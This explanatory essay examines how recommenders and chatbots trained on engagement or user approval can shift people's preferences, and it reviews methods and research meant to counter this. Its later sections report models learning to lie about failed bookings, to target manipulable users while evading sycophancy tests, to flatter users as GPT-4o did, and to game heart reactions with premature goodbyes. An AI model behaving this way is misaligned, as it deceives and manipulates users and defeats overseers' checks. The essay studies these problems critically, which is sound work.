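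On October 14 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta, allowed Florida to enforce a law that bans accounts for children under 14 on platforms with "addictive features". The court accepted protection from addiction as a reason for such laws. According to WLRN's *A federal appeals court upholds Florida's social media law* (2026), it held that Florida's law is probably constitutional, partly because the law covers only platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with features such as unlimited scrolling. The ruling was a preliminary one on free speech and doesn't resolve the scientific dispute over addiction.

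Lawmakers, like engineers, have struggled to specify people's interests. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered another California law, which restricted uses of children's data that were "materially detrimental" to them or not in their "best interests". Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, reports that the court found these terms unconstitutionally vague because a business couldn't tell whether lost sleep or hurt feelings would count. Johnson works for Common Sense Media, which supports such laws.

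AB 1709 avoids that difficulty by defining an addictive feed by its inputs. IBTimes UK describes the definition as covering any feed that uses information about the user or her device to select or prioritize users' posts. A company can check whether its feed does this without measuring anyone's welfare. But engagement isn't part of the definition, so it seems to cover a feed that ranks posts by Mina's own survey answers as well as one that ranks them by how long she is likely to watch.

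## Methods for removing or penalizing the incentive to shift preferences

A recommender trained on Mina's survey answers can gain by changing her answers, just as one trained on her clicks can gain by changing what she clicks. Better measures of what people want therefore do not remove the incentive to shift preferences. Some researchers have tried to address this incentive by judging a recommender's choices against preferences it did not shape, such as those Mina had at the start or those she would have developed without the recommender. Nobody can observe what Mina would have wanted without the app, so these methods depend on a model of how preferences change.

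### Forecasting a recommender's effect before launch

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues proposed that a company estimate how a new recommender would change its users before deploying it. Most simulations of such changes use rules that researchers write by hand. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), for example, draws on existing models of opinion dynamics to study what happens when a recommender wrongly assumes that tastes are fixed. Carroll's team wanted to learn the rules from a platform's logs instead.

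The method represents each item as a list of numbers, x, and a user's preferences at time t as another list, u. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the item's value to her, written x · u. The log contains the items she saw and the one she picked, but not u, so the method infers her preferences from her picks by assuming a *choice model*, a formula for how likely she is to pick each item given her preferences. In the experiments, the probability of a pick is proportional to e^(β x · u), where a larger β means a more predictable user. If β is 1, she is about 2.7 times as likely to pick an item worth 2 to her as an item worth 1, provided both are equally common in the list.

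The forecast then takes three steps:

1. A neural network reads a user's history of lists and picks, and estimates her current preferences as a probability distribution.
2. The choice model turns that estimate into a probability for each possible next pick. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the picks people made.
3. To forecast a new recommender's effect, engineers let it produce a list, sample a pick from the model, add both to the history and repeat. Many such runs show where users' preferences would probably go.

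In the third step, the network has to handle histories that no existing recommender has produced. Carroll and colleagues expect this to work better if the logs come from many different recommenders. Large platforms have such logs because they constantly run experiments. According to Zielnicki and colleagues, Netflix's routine experiments vary what people see about as much as the five-week experiment with eight groups of users did. Capturing slow changes in taste would require longer records.

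### Measuring the distance from a safe shift

Carroll's team names a few ways a user's preferences could develop that it considers reasonably safe, and treats departures from these as suspect, without trying to define which changes are bad. The simplest is for preferences to stay as they were initially, which the team calls a very crude choice because people's tastes change anyway.

The other is the *natural preference shift*, which is how her preferences would have changed without the recommender. Ideally, this would be how preferences change in a user who could see and weigh everything on offer. No such user exists, so the researchers substitute one who receives random recommendations.

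For a recommender π, the distance between the preferences it produces and the safe ones is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ(π) − xₜ · uₜ(safe)]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t from the list that π shows her. Her preferences at that step are uₜ(π), and uₜ(safe) is what they would have been on the safe course. The first product is the item's value under her actual preferences, and the second is its value under the preferences she would have had on the safe course. E averages over chance, and Σ sums over the steps.

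Suppose Mina has used the app for six months. The values below are invented.

| Whose judgement | A quarrel video | A guitar lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Mina now | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Mina at the start | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mina after six months of random videos | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Total** | **1.5** | **1.6** |

If she picks a quarrel video, it adds 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 to her distance from the natural course. A guitar lesson adds 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the measure can be negative, unlike an ordinary distance. It also leaves out any change that doesn't affect the items she picks. If the app had ended her interest in chess and never showed her chess again, D would stay the same. The paper notes that other measures could replace it.

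To train a recommender, the researchers subtract the distances from the engagement score. Rearranged, this is a weighted sum of each picked item's value under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. The three weights were equal in the experiments, so the totals in the table apply. A recommender trained on engagement alone would favor the quarrel video by 0.8 to 0.3, but with the penalty the guitar lesson scores slightly higher. Mina's current preferences still count, so a shift that raised engagement enough would still increase the total.

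### What the penalty did in simulation

The researchers tested this on simulated users, because checking the estimates requires knowing users' true preferences. In the simulation, a preference is a direction on a circle. Users start at around 130 degrees and gradually adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, following a model from economics. Users are more predictable when their preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement by steering them there.

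The table gives cumulative scores averaged over 1,000 runs, for recommenders trained and evaluated with full knowledge of how users change.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same picks judged by initial preferences | Same picks judged by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
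| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove users toward one region of the circle, where they picked items that were worthless on average under their initial preferences. The penalty raised the average value of their picks under those initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21 and cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28.

The loss of engagement is about 30 percent. The paper describes this as slight, but platforms launch new rankers for gains of a tenth of a percent. However, some of the 7.49 came from the shifts that the penalty was meant to prevent. Compared with the unpenalized myopic recommender, the penalized long-horizon one lost only about 7.5 percent. Its high total is weak evidence that users were better off, because it was trained to maximize that total.

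A real company wouldn't know how its users change, so the team also trained recommenders on users simulated by the learned model and then tested them on the "true" users. The penalized recommender scored a total of 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36, while the learned model had predicted 15.15 and 7.17. The model ranked the two correctly but greatly overestimated the score of the unpenalized one, which shifted its users more. Judged by users' natural preferences, that recommender had a predicted score of 1.48 and a true score of −1.83. A company comparing the two forecasts would have picked the better recommender, but it might have launched the harmful one if it approved anything above a fixed threshold.

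The method's most demanding assumption is its model of how people choose. When the researchers tried a wrong model, the estimates of preferences stayed fairly accurate. The wrong model also predicted people's choices less well, which a company could check. But this check would miss some errors. If Mina taps on quarrels impulsively and wishes she didn't, a model that treats every tap as a preference may still predict her taps perfectly. The method would then protect her taste for quarrels as one of her original preferences.

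Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they acknowledge that not every real setting is like this.

Simulated users built from language models are a possible but unproven way around the shortage of suitable data. *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 such agents browse a film site that recommended only action and horror. The agents tended to rate these genres higher as they went on, particularly after more than 20 pages, much as people come to like what they see often. The paper calls for further validation. The agents may be imitating an effect described in their training text, in which case their ratings would be weak evidence of how quickly a particular platform's users change.

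### Two million people with a random feed

Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) tested something close to this baseline in India by replacing the personalized feeds of 2 million people on a TikTok-like app with randomly drawn posts and comparing these users with 6 million whose feeds stayed the same. The experiment did not test a recommender trained with the penalty.

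Over a month, people with random feeds spent 35 percent less time on the app. The most affected users reported moving to other apps. On average, the random-feed group saw 27 percent fewer "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that a classifier rated as abusive. Many of these posts targeted India's Muslim minority. The group was 18 percent more likely to share the toxic posts it did see.

In a survey of more than 8,000 users, political attitudes were indistinguishable between people with the personalized feed and people with the random one, and the survey was large enough to rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points. On this measure, a penalty for departing from the natural course would have had little to penalize. Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes drive most of their behaviour. But the experiment removed personalization for people who had already been using it, so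 it can't rule out earlier influence. The 2020 Meta experiments have the same limitation.

The results also show problems with treating a random feed as "natural". People who leave for another app are influenced by that app's recommender, so their later preferences aren't those of someone without a recommender. A random feed also depends on the pool its posts are drawn from. Kalra's treated users got a random draw from what an average user sees, which the platform's algorithm had already shaped. A draw from everything on the platform would instead reflect whatever people upload most.

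A random feed is also not safe for everyone. Among users who had previously seen the least toxic content, those with random feeds saw about 13 toxic posts in the month, compared with 10 for similar users with personalized feeds. If a company defined the way preferences develop under a random feed as safe, it would count any effect of those extra posts as part of these users' natural development.

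Some platforms already collect data of this kind. The Indian app routinely mixes a few random posts into personalized feeds to learn what people like. But Luo and colleagues found that a week of sleep reminders retrained a recommender and changed people's feeds long after the campaign. Random posts could do the same if the live recommender learned from people's reactions to them, and a company could then no longer use those people's behavior to estimate how preferences shift naturally, without personalization.

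### Taking preferences out of the route to reward

The path-specific objectives proposed by Farquhar and colleagues are meant to ensure that a recommender gains nothing by changing what people want, without requiring anyone to say which changes would be good. Designers first divide the world into parts that the system may use to earn reward and parts that it may not, called *delicate state*. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since ranking them from best to worst might itself be unethical.

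Ordinary training credits an action with all the reward that follows from it. It maximizes U(a, Z(a)), where U is the total reward, a is the action and Z(a) is the course that the delicate state, here the user's preferences, takes after that action. A path-specific objective instead maximizes U(a, Z(ā)), where ā is some default action. The system still gets credit for the action's other effects, but it is trained as though the delicate state would follow its default course whatever the system did.

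The paper illustrates this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A short path to the ice cream runs beside a river, but a person is standing on the path.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Take the short way | Blocked | 10 |
| Barge | 0, and the person falls in | 0 |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and takes the short way, earning a total of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate. When it evaluates barging, it assumes the person would still be on the path afterwards, so the short way would still be blocked. It takes the long way and earns 1. The designers intend this lower score because the reward leaves out something they care about.

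If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does take the short way, because its next calculation starts from where the person is now. A recommender trained like this could respond if Mina took up the guitar because of a friend, but it would gain nothing from a plan to make her take it up. But the objective also gives the agent no reason to pull the person out, and a recommender that had accidentally damaged someone's tastes would have no incentive to repair them.

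Here, designers could get the same behaviour by penalizing the agent 11 points for barging. Path-specific objectives are meant for cases where nobody knows how to write such a penalty.

Farquhar and colleagues tried three versions of the default course on the simulated news site. One held readers' interests at their starting values, another used the interests that random recommendations would have produced, and the third slightly increased each reader's interest in their favorite topic at every step. All three slowed the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts but did not stop it. The random version slowed it slightly more than the others, and each version added less than 15 percent to training time.

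The researchers treated only readers' interests as delicate. They excluded readers' loyalty to the site because they assumed that a site may fairly earn repeat visits by serving people well. Loyalty changed as fast as before. Someone who thinks that feeds build unwanted habits might count loyalty as delicate too. The paper lists the choice of what counts as delicate among its open problems and calls it a complicated ethical decision.

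### Why an experiment can't supply the missing data

Path-specific objectives need even more information than the penalty. A company could estimate the overall effect of a recommendation with a randomized test, but no experiment can measure the path-specific effect of a multi-step plan without further assumptions. Suppose a week of quarrel videos gives Mina a taste for quarrels and also leads her to follow several new accounts. To separate the two effects, engineers would have to observe a version of Mina who followed the accounts but whose tastes hadn't changed. They can compute this in a simulator, where they control every variable. For real users, they would need a good model of how preferences change, which brings back the problems of the first method.

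The two methods also treat unintended preference shifts differently. The penalty lowers a recommender's score whenever users choose things they would not have valued under their initial or natural preferences, even if the shift was a side effect. A path-specific objective removes the reward for causing a shift but does not penalize shifts that occur as side effects, such as the drift that remained on the news site.

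*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes removing an incentive to influence people from hiding it. Training a system with a causal model in which its outputs can't affect certain parts of the user hides the incentive, because influence would still raise engagement in the real world. A company that uses A/B tests to choose the version with the best retention could therefore favor shifts that training ignored. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in their simulation by applying the path-specific score to the outer loop, but a real company would have to change how it decides what to launch.

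No one appears to have published a test of either method on live users. The closest attempt by a platform may be one Facebook (2021) described after studying how recommenders can amplify people's preferences. In an experiment, its countermeasures reduced affected users' exposure to problematic content, and overall engagement rose by 2 percent. This suggests that a company can sometimes limit amplification without losing engagement. But exposure and engagement measure what people saw and did, not whether their preferences shifted less.

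### Eight answers to whose judgement should count

Even with a perfect model of how people change, designers would still have to decide which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. To address this question, Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight objectives, assuming that the designer knows exactly how the user would score every action under each set of preferences they might have.

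In the two examples, a feed could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and an AI trainer could nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. The examples have identical numbers, so any objective based only on the scores must treat them alike. The table shows the best course of action under each objective over ten steps.

| Objective | Who judges each action | Converts Bob and nudges Diana? | Main weakness |
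|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user as she is at that moment | Yes | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Final reward | The user as she is at the end | Yes | Ignores everyone she was before |
| Initial reward | The user as she was at the start | No | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as she would have become without the system | No | Gives up on improving that course, and can still cause harmful influence |
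| Constrained real-time reward | The user at that moment, but the system may not alter how she changes | No | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user at that moment, with no thought for later | No | Allows clickbait and loses capability |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of the user the designer considers right | Depends on the designer | Requires someone to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user, each with a veto | No | Often permits only inaction |

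Final reward gives the system even more freedom to shift preferences than real-time reward does, though it can look reasonable because people often understand an experience better afterwards. If the system converts Bob, the converted Bob gives all ten steps 100 each, for a total of 1,000, compared with 100 for leaving him alone. Real-time reward counts the original Bob's objection to the first conspiracy theory, so converting him takes three steps to earn more than leaving him alone, whereas under final reward it takes one.

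Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out sceptical. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded his preferences, the system keeps him one, and if he loses his belief, it leads him back to it. Asking him for his preferences again every few months might not help, because by then he would give the same answer.

Judging an assistant by a person's initial preferences can also lead it to change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He would never pursue poetry without encouragement, and he would hate being a poet if he became one. An assistant that serves Derek's initial wishes encourages him to write. His new self scores every further day as a poet at −10, but this doesn't affect the assistant's choices because it counts only the original Derek's preferences.

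The natural shifts reward objective also gives the wrong result for Derek, because without the assistant he would have kept wanting to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues place both methods from 2022 under this objective, so those methods share the problem. Scoring a system by preferences it did not influence removes the direct gain from changing preferences, but satisfying those uninfluenced preferences may itself change the person.

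The constrained version of real-time reward rules out such cases by forbidding any policy that alters how the user's preferences develop. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. A tutor or therapy chatbot that followed this rule would often be useless, since people use both to change.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto unambiguous desirability, is meant to allow some beneficial influence. A policy qualifies only if every version of the user would score it at least as high as doing nothing. Among qualifying policies, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one version of the user without making it worse for another. A nudge would qualify if even tired Diana didn't mind it, but in the example she does, so she never becomes her energetic self. All the other objectives can produce policies that at least one version of the user would rate worse than having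 no system.

Kanwal and Tran object in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction, because doing nothing always qualifies. This slightly overstates the point, since inaction passes the first test but fails the second whenever another policy would be at least as good for every version of the user and better for at least one. The objection holds where the versions disagree strongly, as Bob's and Diana's do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action would pass, that may be a reason to ask whether to build the system at all.

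### Who decides which influence is legitimate

A designer who wants to let the trainer nudge Diana but stop the feed from converting Bob must add information that the scores don't include. This could be whether the system's claims were true, whether the person asked for help, or how the new preference affects the person's life. Each method above relies on someone's judgement about such things. With the penalty, engineers decide which shifts are safe and how heavily to weigh them. With path-specific objectives, they decide what is delicate and which default to use.

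Users could make some of these decisions themselves. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets people tell a recommender in ordinary language what they want. Mina might write that she wants guitar lessons and no quarrels after 10 p.m. A language model rates how well sample items fit such requests, and a smaller, faster model learns from these ratings to score every item. The recommender adds this score, multiplied by a weight, to its usual engagement prediction.

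In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, people felt more in control and more satisfied with their recommendations, and engagement didn't fall. The study was tiny and did not test whether the system changed anyone's tastes. But a request, unlike a click, can express how a person wants to be influenced. Someone who hardly ever watches history documentaries can ask for them because she would like to become interested. The platform still decides how much weight requests get unless it lets users set that too, and over time a feed may change what people ask for.

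Kanwal and Tran propose limiting a system's influence on people instead of looking for one correct objective. The system could pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within bounds on how it changes her. One bound would limit conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper commitments. Another would require that, looking back, she mostly endorses what happened. The converted Bob would satisfy the second bound, so it isn't enough on its own. Someone would also have to set the size of every bound. They present the proposal as a starting point for further work. It would need estimates of people's inner states at least as detailed as those in the 2022 simulation.

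Any model good enough to prevent unwanted shifts could also help someone cause them. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) presents a mathematical model of how recommendations reinforce tastes and uses it to move a population's preferences toward a chosen option. It also extends the model to two recommenders with competing aims. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that such modelling adds little to the danger, because a company that wants to influence people in a particular direction can already reward its system for doing so. Avoiding unwanted influence is harder and, in their view, requires a model of how people change.

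The comparison also assumes a designer who cares only about the user's welfare. A platform that earns more when people watch more would have a financial reason to classify shifts that increase watching as natural, and outsiders could check that classification only with access to the platform's logs and its model of users.

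## What carries over to other AI systems trained on human reactions

Chatbot companies collect reactions too. Users can press thumbs up, add a heart, continue the conversation or come back the next day, and companies can train their language models to write replies that get more of these reactions. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell makes claims about click-maximizing feeds, then asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

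The inference from recommenders to more capable AI has four premises:

1. Rewarding a system for people's reactions rewards whatever produces those reactions, including changes in the people.
2. A narrow set of permitted actions does not keep a system's effects narrow.
3. Training finds ways to get reward through people, even if nobody intended it to.
4. More capable systems find more of these ways and use them better.

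If all four are true, an AI trained on human reactions will probably learn to influence people in ways its designers did not choose, even if it can only write text.

Premise 1 is the most secure because it describes only the reward, not what a system will learn from it. In a 2024 example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her later satisfaction could learn that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. It would then support her unhealthy habits, and Alice would end up truly satisfied. The example doesn't depend on a feed, but the incentive matters only if the system discovers it during training, and some training methods don't reveal such incentives.

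### Narrow actions and wide effects

A recommender can't write a post, message Mina or change her settings, so one might expect any harm to stay inside the feed.

In the experiment on X, people who tried the algorithmic feed went on to follow more conservative activists. When Facebook gave more weight to comments, publishers and political parties reportedly changed what they posted. In both cases the software only ordered posts, and the effects spread further through what people then chose to follow or post. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes recommenders as interacting directly with users and indirectly with their preferences, opinions and beliefs.

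For some systems, limiting the actions does limit the relevant effects. A chess program that trains against itself can only move pieces, and its reward depends only on the board. If it later beats someone who gets upset, that reaction has no effect on its training. A feed differs because its reward comes from the same people its choices affect.

Premise 2 is therefore right about effects, but a narrow set of actions limits how precisely a system can steer. Kuaishou's retention system, RLUR, for example, controls only a few weights. "It only recommends videos" describes a limit on what the system can control, which is less reassuring than a limit on its consequences.

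### Whether recommenders pursue a goal

The main dispute is about premise 3. Sceptics point out that most recommenders predict the next reaction and do not plan, and that in years of use they have only ranked items. On this view, the harms people attribute to feeds are side effects of accurate prediction or results of badly chosen targets, such as Facebook's points for comments, and both can occur without a system that steers people toward anything.

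Whether a recommender counts as goal-directed depends on the definition. If any system that scores well on a measure has a goal, then a click predictor has one, but we can infer little from that about what it would do to Mina. A more useful test, based on Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation, is whether the same training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations could not change Mina's tastes. If the recommendations would have been the same, any change in her tastes was a side effect.

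A model that scores each post by the likely reaction to it would probably show no difference, at least if engineers trained it once on a fixed log. The Q-learning recommender in the simulated political feed would probably show one. For RLUR, the answer is unknown. Nobody appears to have published this test for a deployed system.

Recommenders have stayed within their domain, but this is weak evidence about other AI systems. A ranker can't act outside the feed, so it would have stayed there whatever it had learned in training. A model trained only on a user's next tap would also be unlikely to develop long-term plans.

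Recommenders have been selected for engagement for years, across billions of users, yet there is no clear case of a feed that learned to change people for reward. In India, users whose personalized feeds were replaced with random ones for a month had political attitudes indistinguishable from those of users who kept personalized feeds. This evidence challenges the view that rewarding an outcome reinforces any available strategy that produces it. Its proponents' best answer is that most deployed systems optimize over too short a period or have too little control to learn such a strategy, and that companies haven't published the experiments that would reveal it. That is plausible, but it also means recommenders provide little direct support for the view.

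In simulations, simple learning systems found ways to raise engagement by changing users. People who think real recommender systems change users only as a side effect have to explain that result, and why real systems would keep failing to find these strategies as companies optimize over longer periods and use stronger models. Their best answer is that researchers programmed the simulated users to be easy to change. Chatbots are a more realistic test because companies have trained them on the approval of real people.

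### Language models trained on simulated approval

The most detailed experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), still used simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta language model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process with the updated model.

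Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), makes well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. It suits thumbs-up data because it doesn't need to compare two replies to the same message.

The experiment covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings.

| Conversation | Exchanges | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
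| Therapy-like talk | 1 | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking | 2 | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | A user who had tried the action and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

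The original model behaved acceptably, except in some of its advice on risky actions. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the method could find better-rated replies only by random sampling. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems.

Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users sensible enough to reward good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful wishes, it learned to do so with those users while advising the others appropriately. It identified them from cues in their background descriptions, which in the standard version implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions didn't imply this.

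A made-up example shows why targeting raises the total score. Suppose 98 of 100 users give +1 for good advice and −1 for encouragement, while the other two do the opposite. Giving everyone good advice scores 96, and encouraging everyone scores −96. Encouraging only those two and giving the other 98 good advice scores 100, the maximum, and the 98 have no reason to complain.

This also made the harm difficult to detect. Training barely changed the models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity. When 2 percent of users were exploitable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Making safety examples up to 75 percent of the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour.

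The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings and learned a less obvious way to get good ratings, which was to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", but they don't treat it as proof that the model intended to manipulate, because its written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the reply.

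The experiment is good evidence for premise 3 as a claim about learning methods. The model started from safe behaviour and found several harmful ways to raise its score. But the simulated users rewarded harmful replies because the researchers had prompted them to, so the results don't show how many real people would do the same.

Most of the results also don't involve changing the user. In a therapy or political conversation with one exchange, the model gains by catering to the user as she is, much as a myopic feed would keep showing conspiracy theories to someone who already believed them. The conversations about risky actions come closest to an induced preference shift, since the model influences what the user does and then benefits from her better mood, but the researchers describe that set-up as unrealistic. They also tried training over up to ten steps, but it was unstable and did not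 significantly increase harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to the weakness of their method, so the effect of a longer horizon on chatbots remains unknown.

Simulated users can also distort how a conversation develops. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares models' conversations with humans and with simulated users, and its turn-by-turn analysis covers 505 people. The models were more sycophantic than the humans they talked to, but less so than the simulated users. In conversations with humans, sycophancy on either side tended to increase it on the other. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so in its next reply. A simulation could therefore miss an escalation that would occur with real people, and exaggerate other effects.

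### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, so staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

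The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

This was OpenAI's early assessment, and the company didn't publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The episode is therefore suggestive evidence that training on approval produced the flattery. It is better evidence about the effects of selecting models by user approval. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but none reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The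 company launched the model because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

People who read the replies noticed a problem that the live metrics missed, which is the reverse of what happened at Pinterest. Human review is therefore a more useful check for chatbot companies than for feed designers, provided the companies let it overrule the metrics.

Sceptics can attribute GPT-4o's sycophancy to a badly chosen training target. Rewarding a model for approval of each reply can teach it to flatter users without any plan to change them. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Rewarding longer-term reactions might reduce flattery that people tire of, but it could also encourage dependence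 on the chatbot.

### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, reports a more controlled test of training on real people's approval. The test used the heart, or "Love", reactions that people gave to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1 percent of replies received one. The team trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

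The team chose hearts partly because hearts were correlated with retention. After controlling for several other factors, they found that new users who marked 10 percentage points more of the replies with a heart on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week.

The team then randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts.

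| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28 percent increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in emotional conversations such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. Safety scores also fell somewhat.

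The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often add a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Because only the weight varied, this is stronger evidence than the GPT-4o episode that rewarding approval changes how a chatbot treats people. It supports one part of premise 3, that training finds unintended routes to reward. But saying goodbye earns reward because of when people tap hearts, and doesn't depend on changing what they want. If anything, it shortens conversations, and Han and colleagues suspect that it trades long-term engagement for short-term approval. A system steering people toward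 heavier use probably wouldn't do that.

### Chatbots tuned for engagement

By 2026 Meta had described a product with a target much closer to a feed's. Its AI characters chat with people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for entertainment and company. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 successive versions, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024.

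In week-long A/B tests, seven of those eight increased engagement compared with the version they were tested against. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4 percent in depth (how much they used them, if at all). Mature feeds often gain only a tenth of a percent from a new ranker. This comparison somewhat overstates the chatbots' advantage, because the product was new and some of the gains came from added features. Letting users request pictures, for instance, increased breadth by 1.7 percent.

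The training resembles that of many recommenders in that it optimizes over a short horizon, within a larger loop that selects for return visits. Most of the reward came from a model trained on paid annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging. Reinforcement learning then improved one reply at a time, given a fixed conversation up to that point. The company ran live tests to see whether people came back more often and chatted more.

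Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or press thumbs up. They did not use these predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to press thumbs up near the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common. They also often skipped the button after a useful clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the thumbs-up prediction favoured long answers over questions. Nie and colleagues used the predictions only to help select examples for an earlier stage of training.

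Version 12 was trained too hard on an imperfect reward. In 70.7 percent of comparisons, the reward model for user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. Among real users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9 percent. The replies also contained far more emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

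Live testing therefore revealed a reply style that the reward model rated more highly than people did. But it corrected the system toward engagement, so it would also have rewarded a version that made people lonelier or more dependent if they chatted more as a result. The published results cover engagement, reply style and how well characters follow instructions, but not whether users' beliefs, habits or well-being changed.

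Other research from 2026 suggests that real people do reward flattery. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, that tested 11 leading language models. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. For 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers thought the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

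The researchers then ran experiments with 2,405 people. Some read about hypothetical conflicts, while others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. A single sycophantic interaction reduced people's willingness to apologize or repair the relationship by up to 28 percent. Yet Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* reports that participants trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more likely to want to use that AI again. They also rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective, which suggests they didn't notice the flattery.

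This is good evidence that chatbots can influence people and that people would approve of the behaviour that influences them, so training on approval could create an incentive for that behaviour. The experiments didn't vary how the models were trained, so they can't show that training on approval made the models sycophantic. Cheng's team worries about a feedback loop in which people's preference for agreeable chatbots discourages companies from correcting the sycophancy.

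### What separates a chatbot from a feed

A recommender can only show Mina videos that someone has already made, while a chatbot can write her a new reply. Kuaishou's OneRec selects a video by generating three tokens, while replies from Meta's AI characters average about 50 to 65 tokens. Longer strings allow more possible outputs, though most of them would be useless. A video can also be more moving than a paragraph, but a chatbot can tailor an argument to one person and respond to each doubt as soon as she raises it. Creators change what a feed has to offer as they learn what gets promoted, but more slowly and for whole audiences.

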